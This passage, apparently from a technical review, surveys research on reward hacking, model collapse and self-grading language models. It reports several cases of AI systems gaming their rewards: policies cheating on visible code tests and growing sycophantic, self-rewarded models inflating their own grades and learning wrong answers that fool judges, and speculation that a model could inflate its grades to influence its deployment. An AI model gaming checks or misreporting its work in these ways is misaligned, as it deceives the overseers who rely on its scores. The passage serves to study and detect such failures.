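| (2, 2) | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | −10 | (4.32, −10) | 4 | −5.68 |

Compactness holds in all three rows, but in the second the proxy leaves the person better off, because compactness implies harm only if y can fall far enough. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, including some that lead to the same harm. For example, squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 breaks compactness without changing which states are better, so the robot does the same damage as before.

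Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute left out of the robot's objective starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse for the person than the starting state. When the condition holds, a robot that settles on a final state leaves the person worse off than at the start. The first row meets this condition and the second doesn't.

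Actual Balance plausibly describes a language model that already writes fairly good answers, since those answers have many qualities that no annotator checked. But these theorems describe optimisation carried to its extreme, which a policy under a KL limit may stop well short of, and they don't predict how soon the harm begins. Harm also isn't inevitable in every model of a proxy. In the best-of-100 example, true quality keeps rising however hard the system selects.

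Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask under what conditions an agent could pass an idealised form of alignment training and still drive human value below a catastrophic level as its optimising power grows. They find such conditions for several kinds of proxy. They favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also lists limiting optimisation as one way to reduce the risk from a wrong objective.

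Another remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can reach the best state if the proxy always includes the attributes to which true utility is most and least sensitive, and the robot holds the others constant. Neth replies that anyone able to measure all this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping optimisation when true utility starts to fall, then building a better proxy. This requires much less outside information, but someone still has to know whether true utility is rising or falling.

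### Ensembles and the errors they share

One way to look for problems without new labels is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data.

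The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. In a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more under optimisation. When two reward models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Reward models also gave much lower scores to answers selected by a model with different pretraining than that model did. The gap was smaller between models with the same pretraining, which suggests that they shared some mistakes.

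Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into a single score, using the average, the median, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. These ensembles were more robust than single models, especially when their members were pretrained differently. But policies still learned to exploit errors that all five shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats.

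Suppose each of five reward models makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and all of them overrate long answers by 0.5. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.45 but doesn't reduce the shared 0.5 bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a growing ensemble leads to the policy favoured by its average reward, which includes any shared bias. An ensemble uses no outside information beyond the original labels, so it can't reveal a mistake that every member learned from those labels.

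### Warning signs inside the reward model

A reward model compresses each answer into an internal representation before scoring it, and that representation may contain signs of an exploit that the score leaves out. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model trained to keep only the information in an answer that predicts human preference. In InfoRM's internal representation, answers that exploit the reward tend to lie far from those the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

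They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the original answers vary in each direction. If z is the code of the new answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the original codes, then

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose a code has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the average by 2 in the first number has D² = 4, which is unremarkable. One that differs by only 0.5 in the second has D² = 25. If the codes follow a bell curve, the chance of a D² that large is about 4 in a million.

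The method flags an answer when this chance is below a threshold such as 1%. The share of flagged answers, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, is a running measure of reward hacking, and developers can stop training when it rises. They can also add a distance penalty to the reward, which restricts the policy less than a KL penalty on every word. Miao and colleagues found the pattern in four language models and 15 datasets.

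However, distance does not measure quality. A much better answer might also be unusual, and an exploit that resembles ordinary answers would go undetected. The method needs only the original policy's answers as a reference, but to confirm that outliers were exploits, the researchers used GPT-4's judgements, which are a weaker check than human ones. The diagnostic also depends on the special training. *InfoRM* (2024) found that outliers in a standard reward model were not necessarily exploits.

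*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a detector of reward hacking against an opponent. The opponent, a language model called the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. The detector, a small network called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal encoding of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it, so each has to keep adapting to the other.

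The Auditor needs examples of both genuine answers and exploits. The genuine examples are answers that people preferred and that also pass a task-specific measurement. To find exploits, the method compares the Hacker's answer with the human-preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. The Hacker's answer is suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer but the codes of these two answers lie in different directions from the rejected answer's code.

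A new policy then trains with the Auditor frozen, using the reward R · Aᵞ, where γ controls the strength of the penalty. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model's average scores were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, those averages give rewards of about 0.72 for a genuine answer and 0.04 for an exploit.

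The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming of code tests | Hidden code tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No protection | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
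| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM, 2024 version | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did best on every measure except helpfulness, where it nearly matched unprotected training. But the policy still gamed the code tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also transferred poorly between some kinds of exploit. When it was trained on exploits involving code and tested on other kinds, or the reverse, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62 at separating exploits from genuine answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

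The method needs access to a fixed reward model's internals and outside measurements to choose the Auditor's genuine examples. Those measurements stop before the protected training begins, so the frozen Auditor becomes another fixed proxy. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand being optimised against because it has already faced an opponent trying to evade it. They acknowledge that it may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data.

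### Discounting rewards that are uncertain

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight when there is reason to distrust it. The method uses two kinds of disagreement to decide this. Disagreement within an ensemble of networks that estimate the value of each action suggests that the agent lacks experience there, and disagreement between annotators about the reward suggests that the goal itself is unclear.

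In small grid worlds, the method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Singha also tested it on simulated walking and hopping robots and reports almost no safety violations with up to 30% noise in the annotations. The experiments did not involve language models, and the feedback came from three artificial annotators rather than people. With real people, the method would need several ratings of the same behaviour, which is more outside information than an ordinary ensemble requires.

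It doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it assumes that larger errors come with more uncertainty. Some exploits survived the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues because all the reward models made similar mistakes about them, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

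## Models trained on their own output

In model collapse, language models lose touch with human writing even though they have no reward to exploit. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, attribute it to three kinds of error that build up over the generations:

- Sampling error occurs because a finite dataset always leaves something out. They consider this the main cause.
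- Expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe two separate clusters.
- Optimisation error occurs when training fails to find the best fit, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

### Rare cases disappear first

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose each generation learns the exact frequencies of a set of phrases from 1,000 samples of the previous generation's output. A phrase that makes up 1% of the original text will almost certainly appear in the first sample, but one that makes up 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent. The next model then gives the missing phrase a probability of zero, so no later model can produce it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse.

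Phrases can disappear but never return, so eventually only one is left. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this total collapse. Each phrase's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency. Long before then, the output may have little variety and bear little resemblance to the original, a stage Shumailov and colleagues call late model collapse.

### Refitting a bell curve

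The same thing happens to a normal distribution. Draw 100 samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from that one, and repeat. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. This slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures spread around the samples' own mean, which is closer to them than the true mean is. With n samples,

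expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance

If n is 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

The usual correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The table, in which "typical" means the median of many runs, shows how both can be true.

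| Generations | Average variance, maximum likelihood | Typical variance, maximum likelihood | Average variance, unbiased | Typical variance, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% | 100% | 5% |

The variance happens to grow in a few runs, which keeps the average across runs up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run, since nobody trains a large language model many times and averages the results.

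The mean also drifts. With the unbiased estimate, the mean's average squared distance from its starting point equals the original variance after 100 generations and keeps growing. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the fitted distribution and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the drifting mean causes this growth, not the shrinking variance, so the theorem describes two separate problems.

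### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model.

The researchers measured perplexity on real articles from a test set. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely options. Fine-tuning on real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. The paper doesn't explain why this comparison starts below 34. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

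The later models wrote more text that the original model considered highly probable, but they also wrote some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

The way the models generated text probably contributed to these results. The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it would narrow the output of even a perfect model. In the bell-curve example, discarding the least likely 10% of samples cuts the variance by about 38% per generation, compared with 1% from sampling error. Less than 1% of the variance remains after ten generations.

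### Replacing data or accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most experiments threw away the old data after each generation. On the internet, generated text accumulates alongside human text. They compared the two situations mathematically in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs. Each generation adds T data points with noise of variance σ². If c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the expected error of the nth model is

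Replacing: c · n

Accumulating: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When data accumulate, the ith batch makes up 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise therefore has 1/i of the effect on the model and 1/i² of the effect on the squared error.

A larger dataset isn't enough by itself. The middle column below shows roughly what happens when each generation trains on a growing dataset generated entirely by the previous model.

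| Generation | Replacing, same size | Replacing, growing size | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

(Errors are multiples of the first model's error.)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Replacing the training stories with model output increased the error on test stories, while adding the output to the existing stories kept the error the same or reduced it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether models stay close to a fixed starting dataset, which need not be human-written.

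Some losses can go unnoticed even when the error is bounded. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

It is also unclear how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports on a study which found that even tiny amounts may be enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more is needed than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small, fixed proportions aren't sufficient. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a model can stop improving as its dataset grows if as little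 as 0.1% of the data is synthetic.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three are based on performance on real data, and count a model as collapsed if its performance gets catastrophically worse, gets worse at all, or gets worse without limit. Four are based on the model's output, and count it as collapsed if the output loses variance, loses or blurs together whole categories, loses rare cases, or includes things that would never occur in real data. The eighth defines collapse as a change in how much a model improves with more data.

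These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this wasn't collapse under several common definitions, though the invented text fits another definition.

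They also question how soon collapse would happen. In the phrase example, the expected number of generations until only one phrase is left is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Total collapse is the last stage, though, and rare phrases can disappear much earlier. However large the dataset, a phrase expected to appear in it once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation.

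Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely if developers keep real data and continue to improve its quality, but that models will lose some rare cases. They don't know how many or how quickly. Their conclusion seems a fair reading of the evidence, although two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation paper.

### Filtering by an outside check

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites 2024 research showing that filtering or correcting synthetic data before training on it can also prevent collapse. Suppose a model writes programs, 20% of which are faulty. If a set of tests rejects 90% of the faulty programs and none of the good ones, only 2.4% of the programs left to train the next generation are faulty. The tests are external feedback, so errors can become rarer from one generation to the next instead of building up.

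A filter can only remove outputs, so it cannot restore an unusual but correct solution that the model has stopped producing. A filter that favours common answers can also worsen the loss of variety, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 finding that biased selection can speed up collapse.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent collapse without an outside check by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence. This result is theoretical, and such a filter can be useful only if confidence separates good outputs from bad ones, because it would keep any mistakes the model was confident about.

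*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned model was more confident about its own text than about unfamiliar text. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, therefore makes training ignore any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so the model learns mainly from less predictable tokens. In September 2026, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) described the method as the subject of a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

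Parker reports that models trained with truncated cross-entropy tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data. That figure comes from a test in *ForTIFAI* in which a billion-parameter language model had to prefer true statements about its training text to false ones. The researchers defined failure as accuracy below 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The model failed between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three generations with truncated cross-entropy. The paper's conclusion gives a lower figure of 1.7 times.

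Its broader benchmark results are less encouraging. The table shows the same model's average score on grammar, common sense and factual recall after training on Wikipedia articles.

| Training method | Real data only | After five rounds with synthetic data | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 points |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 points |

The new method scored higher at both stages, but its score fell by just as much between them. On this measure, it seems to have improved training in general without making the model more resistant to synthetic data. The threshold also needs to be chosen carefully, because in a bell-curve simulation 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found that a related method, the focal loss, left a self-trained model underconfident, and that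 adjusting the model's temperature largely corrected this.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

A similar loop can form without any training. Many chatbots search for documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates what happens when the same model wrote some of those documents.

In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of sources, which at first were web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which became sources for later rounds. Druck and Smith used 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For questions that compare named things, such as which restaurants in a city are best, they counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same ones. For more general questions,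 they counted the answers as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged every pair they checked to be paraphrases.

Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 questions that compare named things.

| How the model's articles entered the sources | Collapsed after first round | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced every source each round | 3.0% | 88.1% |
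| Replaced one source each round | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Joined a searchable pool with the originals | 2.0% | 77.2% |

Answers to 22.8% of the questions had collapsed after the model's articles replaced one source, compared with 28.7% after the articles replaced every source. In control runs without these articles, the answers didn't collapse.

The final answers depended partly on chance. When asked for the best streamers on Twitch, the model at first mentioned xQc in half its answers, but by the fifth round in all of them. It stopped mentioning Ninja, whom it had often mentioned before. Even names that appeared in all ten of the first answers dropped out about 7–10% of the time.

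Druck and Smith found that the model cited its own articles far more often than other sources. In the second round of the simulation that replaced one source at a time, it cited 38.9% of its own articles, 9.4% of the original sources that a detector classified as AI-generated, and 7.4% of those classified as human-written. The model's articles answered the question more directly, which explains some of the difference. But among sources that GPT-5.2 gave full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own and 13.3% of the others. In a regression that controlled for eight measures of quality, being the model's own work added 26 percentage points to an article's citation rate. It is unclear whether the model preferred its own style or conclusions that matched its own reasoning.

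These simulations don't show that RAG collapse is already happening, because they assume that the model's articles get published and enter its search results, and that nobody publishes anything new from another source. Druck and Smith also told the model not to change its answer when expanding it into an article, whereas a human editor might change it. But some of the conditions for collapse may already exist. Druck and Smith estimate that 42.7% of the sources ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were AI-generated, though they couldn't tell which ones came from ChatGPT itself.

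### Why this isn't reward hacking

In the basic form of model collapse, each model fits its training data as closely as it can, but the data have drifted away from the original. No system exploits a reward. The drift in the data also distinguishes model collapse from training collapse and representation collapse.

An internal score can improve while the real result gets worse. Suppose the bell curve's variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and its mean has stayed the same. The loss is the average negative log of the probability density the fitted curve gives to each data point, so lower is better.

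| | Loss on its own samples | Loss on original data |
|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| After the variance has fallen to 37% | 0.92 | 1.78 |

The scores in the first column improve because the model's own samples have become easier to predict. A developer who saw only that column would wrongly think the model was improving.

Reward hacking can return if developers use a score, such as the model's confidence, to select synthetic data. Outputs that score higher than they should are then more likely to enter the next training set, as in the best-of-100 example.

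### Looking for what is missing

The most direct way to detect model collapse is to measure each generation's loss on human data that no generation has trained on. The data should predate widespread AI text or have a reliable record of their origin, because a test set contaminated with AI text may shift in the same direction as the models.

Average loss can miss the early stage of collapse. In a hypothetical test set where 1% of cases are rare, a model's loss could fall from 2.00 to 1.98 on common cases and rise from 4.0 to 5.9 on rare ones, and its average loss would still improve slightly, from 2.020 to 2.019. Developers therefore need to measure rare cases separately. Similarly, *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that detectors of synthetic text should look at the rare end of a dataset's distribution, citing research showing that collapse cuts off that end instead of thinning the whole distribution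 evenly. It also notes that a language model can remain fluent while becoming less factually accurate.

A random test set needs about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including even one example of something that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Collecting rare cases deliberately is more efficient, but developers then have to know what to look for.

The measured difference between two models also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose a model drops 10 of 100 equally common phrases and divides their probability equally among the rest. KL(new ‖ old), which reinforcement learning uses as a penalty, is only about 0.105 because it averages over the phrases the new model still produces. KL(old ‖ new) is infinite because it averages over all the original phrases, and the new model gives 10 of them zero probability.

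Diversity is easier to measure because it doesn't require a human test set. Druck and Smith counted the distinct words and names in each set of ten answers, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning and how consistently they ranked the same names. But low diversity isn't always a fault, since a factual question should get the same answer every time. High diversity can also mislead, because a model that invents coloured jackrabbits may use a wide range of words. To tell useful variety from noise, developers have to compare the output with human sources. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study that made this kind of comparison and found that chatbots exposed people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did.

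## Language models that grade their own answers

A language model that writes its own training data can also grade it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. They trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones, then repeated the process, using the updated model to write and score the answers. These scores take little effort to produce, and they cover tasks such as essay writing, where no program can check the answer.

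Large commercial models now use versions of this method. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own judge during training and that Kimi K2 learns from comparisons between its own answers. Neither developer reports how well the judge's scores match the truth.

Zhou cites Simonds and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that training a model on rewards it assigned itself improved its performance. But this kind of training can also raise the grades without improving the answers, because the model may learn to give higher grades or to write answers that look better than they are.

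### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting studied grade inflation in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model in three ways:

- In the control condition, the model wrote only an answer, and the reward was the answer's true score.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the self-grade condition, the grade was the reward.

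The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade set the reward.

A short proof explains why grades should rise. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that writing "1" always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1. An agent that always writes "1" has a value of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and no policy can do better. An agent that works honestly for one step and then follows the best possible policy gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

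1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 in reward for each honest step, however far ahead it plans. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, this agent doesn't have to find out whether it can alter its reward, because it includes the grade in every response.

The proof describes the best policy, which training might not find. But a grade is only a few characters long, so a model will often write a high one by chance, and the resulting reward makes the model more likely to write high grades again. The model doesn't need to understand how its reward works for this to happen, so the process is compatible with Turner's view that training doesn't usually produce agents that pursue reward.

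The three tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. For summaries, the true score was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary.

When Llama was rewarded with its own grade for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its ROUGE score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative otherwise.

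Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as overconfidence that remains without an incentive. Some of it may come from the choice of measure, because a good one-sentence summary can use quite different words from the reference. A model that reasonably gave such a summary 0.8 would still seem to be inflating its grade. The difference of about 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence of the effect of control over the reward.

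Mistral inflated its grades in the self-grade condition but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together. But the reward in this condition didn't depend on whether the answer was right, so Mistral may simply have kept an ability it had before training.

The experiment was small and the exploit was very simple. Africa and Ting warn, though they didn't test this, that taking the grade out of the reward may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades, since it could do so to influence whether people deploy it.

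### Rewarding the answer but not the grade

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed the direct incentive to write high grades. After each answer from Qwen3.5-2B, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without criteria. That number became the answer's reward, but the reply containing the number earned a reward only for being valid.

Zhong used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each of the 60 runs used the same 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. In half the runs, when asking the model for a reward, Zhong told it that it was in training and could use this chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong simply asked for a grade.

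The runs started from the same model and used the prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one expressed loyalty to "the Party", and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One praised its answer within the answer itself, calling it "a complete and well-structured draft", and gave it full marks.

The lack of criteria probably explains much of this variety. Before training, the model rated its own answers highly. When Zhong asked it to grade 248 of them, 71 of the replies contained a single number, and 42 of those were a 9. When most answers get similar grades, small random differences can determine which style training reinforces first, and later updates then build on that style.

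Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models tended to say yes to any question, which makes their claims to be conscious or suffering hard to interpret. Most of the prompts had no correct answer, so the runs can't show how far the model's grades differed from the quality of its answers.

### The hidden-anchor audit

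Zhou ran a similar loop on grade-school maths problems. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model with a direct preference method to make answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected for the same question. After two rounds, Zhou used the hidden anchor, comparing the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions with the correct numbers.

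The 94% pass rate and the accuracy of about 20% are averages over three such runs, which used a 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off. In a longer, five-round experiment, the judge kept accepting about 90% of answers and accuracy stayed roughly flat.

To find the cause, Zhou repeated the training but based the reward on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The inflation therefore came from optimising the verdicts, not from the training method.

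Since the writer and the judge were the same model, training might just have made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by using the untrained model as a fixed judge. On a sample of 128 questions, this judge accepted 65% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this rose from 44% to 93%. The answers themselves must have become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and were well structured but contained arithmetic errors.

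The effect does not always appear. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none. The effect was also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which was a much stricter judge before training, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### How large the gap can become

Let A be the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is

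p = A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F

Subtracting A gives the proxy gap:

p − A = (1 − A)F − AM

The first term is the credit wrong answers get, and the second is the credit correct answers lose. Before training, Zhou's model had A = 0.209, F = 0.651 and M = 0.036, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* identifies a similar imbalance in self-rewarding models, which can overrate their confident mistakes and then reinforce them.

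F can't be more than 1 and M can't be less than 0, so

p − A ≤ 1 − A

This bound only restates the fact that a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. Finding out how close training brings the gap to the bound requires experiments. The bound in the table uses accuracy before training, which is reasonable because accuracy barely changed in the main experiment.

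| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, maths without reasoning | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion parameters, maths without reasoning | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4 billion parameters, maths with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The main result therefore depends on switching off the model's reasoning, which Zhou did to lower its accuracy without changing the task. Few developers would train a maths model this way. With reasoning on, the gap was less than an eighth as large. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the model gave far fewer of them.

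A model's accuracy can also be low without a handicap if the task is hard enough. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write programs with reasoning on, and about 30% of the programs passed hidden tests. Before any training, the model judged its own programs correct at a rate 27.5 percentage points above their true success rate.

Selection made this gap larger. With one program per problem, and a slightly different way of counting, the gap was 0.20. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap rose to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Almost none of the extra proxy score was real quality, compared with half in the earlier best-of-100 calculation.

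The judge's estimates also depended heavily on its instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B chose among the same sets of 16 programs, it underestimated their success rate by 0.11 with a strict prompt and overestimated it by 0.72 with a lenient one.

### Why other judges accept the same answers

If the model had only learned to exploit its own quirks as a judge, a different judge should catch its mistakes. Zhou therefore used several other models that were not involved in the training to judge the answers.

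| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

All the judges accepted more wrong answers after training, although Llama's increase was modest. Requiring three judges to agree hardly helped. The panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone. These figures come from the panel's best run, and its average over three runs was 65%.

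The judges' mistakes were correlated, which weakens a panel. As a simplified example, suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. All three would accept 36.5% of wrong answers, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated, because the plausible answers tend to fool all of them. If training made every wrong answer look plausible, all three would accept 72.9%.

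Zhou proves that other voting rules have the same weakness. Zhou assumes that each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and that an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. The result covers unanimous votes, majority votes and averages. When wrong answers become more plausible, no such rule can become better at rejecting them.

When a model was trained with unanimous approval from the panel as the reward, the share of its wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The model's true accuracy did not change. Policies similarly exploit errors that the reward models in an ensemble share.

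### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also tried telling the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the model's answer if uncertain. On the sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the model's answer only if they matched. The judge could still see the model's answer, but false acceptances fell to 1.2%.

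An instruction to solve the problem doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the solution. The judge can read a plausible answer and agree with it. Once the verdict depends on a match, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge works independently, and S is its accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, then

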